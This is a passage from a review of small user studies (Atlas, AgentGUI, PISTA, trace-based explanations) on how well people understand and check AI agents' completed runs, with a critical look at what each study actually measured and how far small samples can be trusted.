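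The lower weight of advice may not mean that people understood the alternatives. Someone who took the middle of the numbers on the screen would also move less towards an extreme, and five participants said they had relied on the median. Four others looked for the one correct analysis, although there wasn't one. People's stated range of plausible answers hardly widened when they saw several analyses (an effect of 0.09, with an interval from −0.23 to 0.39). If they had understood how much the answer depended on the analyst's choices, many should have become less certain.

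The effect may also be smaller in practice, because the single analysis was always extreme and a real agent's result will often be nearer the middle. The researchers also departed from their registered plan by removing extreme values of weight of advice.

Participants spent over two minutes longer when shown several analyses than when shown one, and they reported more mental effort. The researchers suggest that showing a sample of three could be a good compromise. However, the estimated difference between three and nine (−0.20, with an interval from −0.74 to 0.34) is too imprecise to rule out a considerable extra benefit from showing all nine.

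Even two figures might be enough for the tenant. If the report gave one rent for furnished flats and one for unfurnished, she would know which applied to her. But the agent would have to recognise that the difference mattered, and in this experiment human experts had already done that part.

### How well people feel they understand a run

Suh and colleagues built Atlas, a workspace that shows an agent's run as a tree of the paths it took, postponed or rejected. They tested it with 14 researchers, who each submitted two research goals. An agent worked on each goal for 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 items, such as papers it had found, hypotheses and experiments. Each participant then reviewed one run in Atlas and the other in an ordinary chat window with a file viewer, spending about 20 minutes on each.

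Participants gave Atlas a median rating of 6.0 for making the agent's decisions clear, compared with 3.8 for the chat window. All 14 preferred Atlas for this, and their median workload rating was 8.8 out of 20 with Atlas and 12.0 with the chat window. The chat log mentioned the same rejected paths, but participants often missed them. So giving people the full record isn't enough if they can't find the important parts.

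These gains are all self-reported. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that the study doesn't show whether people checked the agent's work more accurately or did better research afterwards. Earlier sections showed that ratings and performance can diverge, and the tree could widen that gap. The tree includes a reason for each rejected path, and a plausible but false reason could make a decision seem just as clear as a true one.

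### Answering questions about a run

Zhao and colleagues tested understanding more directly, using AgentGUI, which also displays agents' work. Eight people used it to answer factual questions about one run, such as how long the agent had spent on each part and which files it had produced. They answered questions about another run using an existing dashboard that offered the same kinds of information. The runs lasted between 19 and 40 minutes, and people answered 14 or 15 questions about each.

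| | Existing dashboard | AgentGUI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per question | 145 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Correct answers | 80% | 93% |

Both differences are statistically significant (p = .023 for time and p = .031 for accuracy), although one low score of 50% with the dashboard contributed to the accuracy gap.

These scores can't rise just because a display looks clear. But the researchers chose the questions and told participants where to look, so the test measured how well people could find a fact once they knew to look for it. The tenant's difficulty comes earlier, because she doesn't know to ask about the deleted listings.

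### Explaining what the agent did

Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, asked people to explain an agent's work in their own words. Sixteen people each completed two financial tasks, using a different version of a spreadsheet agent for each task. One version, PISTA, paused at each step, showed its formulas and reasons, and let people correct it. The other made all its changes at once and then gave a summary, so its users were in a position like the tenant's.

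After each task, participants explained what the agent had done and why. The researchers counted the parts of each explanation that mentioned a step, a mechanism, a formula, an error or a particular cell or value. Explanations averaged 4.38 such parts after participants used PISTA and 2.94 after they read the summary (p = .015).

The count measures detail rather than correctness. PISTA also named each formula as it went, so people could score higher by repeating what they had just read. They completed about as much of the task with either version (53% and 50%) and found only slightly more problems with PISTA (2.12 against 1.75 per session).

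Participants also said they trusted PISTA more, and one "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" when checking it. Since people completed only about half of each task with PISTA, checking it less could be a mistake.

Sabouri and colleagues conclude that people need to take part in an agent's decisions as it makes them, and that better ways of reviewing finished work are not enough. Their experiment can't establish this, because the people who reviewed finished work got only a summary. The AgentGUI results suggest that a better display of a finished run can help too. Taking part is also impractical when an agent works overnight.

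### Explanations built from the log

In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) use a program to turn the agent's log into an explanation for the user. A language model first divides the user's request into separate requirements. At every step, the program then records whether the agent's next action treats each requirement as settled and whether the log contains evidence that it is.

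In the lease example, one requirement might be that no other clause withdraws the permission to sublet. If the agent had read only clause 14 before answering, the program would label this requirement "ungrounded", meaning the agent treated it as settled without evidence. Finally, the model turns this structured report into prose. The method can't recover anything missing from the log. It would also miss clause 22 if none of the listed requirements covered other clauses.

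The human evaluation covered 32 runs in which agents answered questions using tools such as web search. Raters worked through the original log of each run before judging whether the explanations matched it. They rated 97% of the explanations built from structured reports positively overall, but only 22% of those the same model wrote directly from the log. The model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, is small, so a stronger one might need the structured reports less.

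An LLM judge rated 83% of the directly written explanations positively overall. It assessed faithfulness by comparing each explanation with the program's structured report, without seeing the log. The figures in the table were calculated from the published percentages for 86 explanations, with the human ratings taken as correct.

| What the LLM judge rated | Good explanations accepted | Bad explanations accepted (false acceptance) | Discrimination |
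|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 50 of 70 (71%) | 2 of 16 (13%) | 59 points |
| Overall quality | 47 of 53 (89%) | 22 of 33 (67%) | 22 points |

The judge was much better at spotting unfaithful explanations than at spotting those people considered poor overall. Comparing a text with a structured record may be easier than giving a general verdict. But the judge was strict about faithfulness and rejected 20 explanations that people had accepted.

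Vineis and colleagues wrote these explanations for users, but nobody tested them on users who hadn't seen the log. The raters could tell an explanation was faithful because they had the context a user would lack.

### What the five measures test

| Study | What it measured | What this shows about a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | change in belief | how strongly one result swayed them |
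| Suh and colleagues | ratings of clarity and effort | their impression |
| Zhao and colleagues | correct answers and time | whether they could find facts when asked |
| Sabouri and colleagues | detail in their own explanations | how much they could describe, correctly or not |
| Vineis and colleagues | ratings by people who knew the log | nothing directly, since only the text was under test |

Only the AgentGUI study scored readers' answers as right or wrong. None of the five studies measured how often people accept a report that reaches a wrong conclusion because it leaves something out. Researchers could test this by giving people reports on finished runs, half of them with a serious omission, and asking whether they would act on each one.

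### How far to trust such small studies

In four of the studies, each participant used both displays, so differences between people matter less than with separate groups, but a few people can still change the result. The AgentGUI study had eight participants, and its test calculated the difference between displays for each of the 256 possible ways of swapping the two displays' labels within each person's results. A p-value of .023 means that six of the 256 gave a difference at least as large as the observed one, so one or two people with different results could have made it non-significant.

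Small studies usually reach significance only when the measured effect is large, so their estimates tend to be too high. The Path Maps and AgentGUI studies are therefore better evidence for the direction of their main effects than for the size of those effects.

The studies have weaknesses that more participants would not fix. Three tested readers on only two to four analysis questions, runs or spreadsheet tasks, and other tasks might give different results. Most participants were students, researchers or people used to working with AI, and each team tested a system or method it had developed.

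The Atlas study's questions are a bigger problem than its sample size. If all 14 people in a random sample prefer something, the 95% confidence interval for the share of similar people who prefer it runs from about 77% to 100%. A larger study with the same questions would narrow that range, but it wouldn't show whether people who use Atlas understand the agent's work any better.
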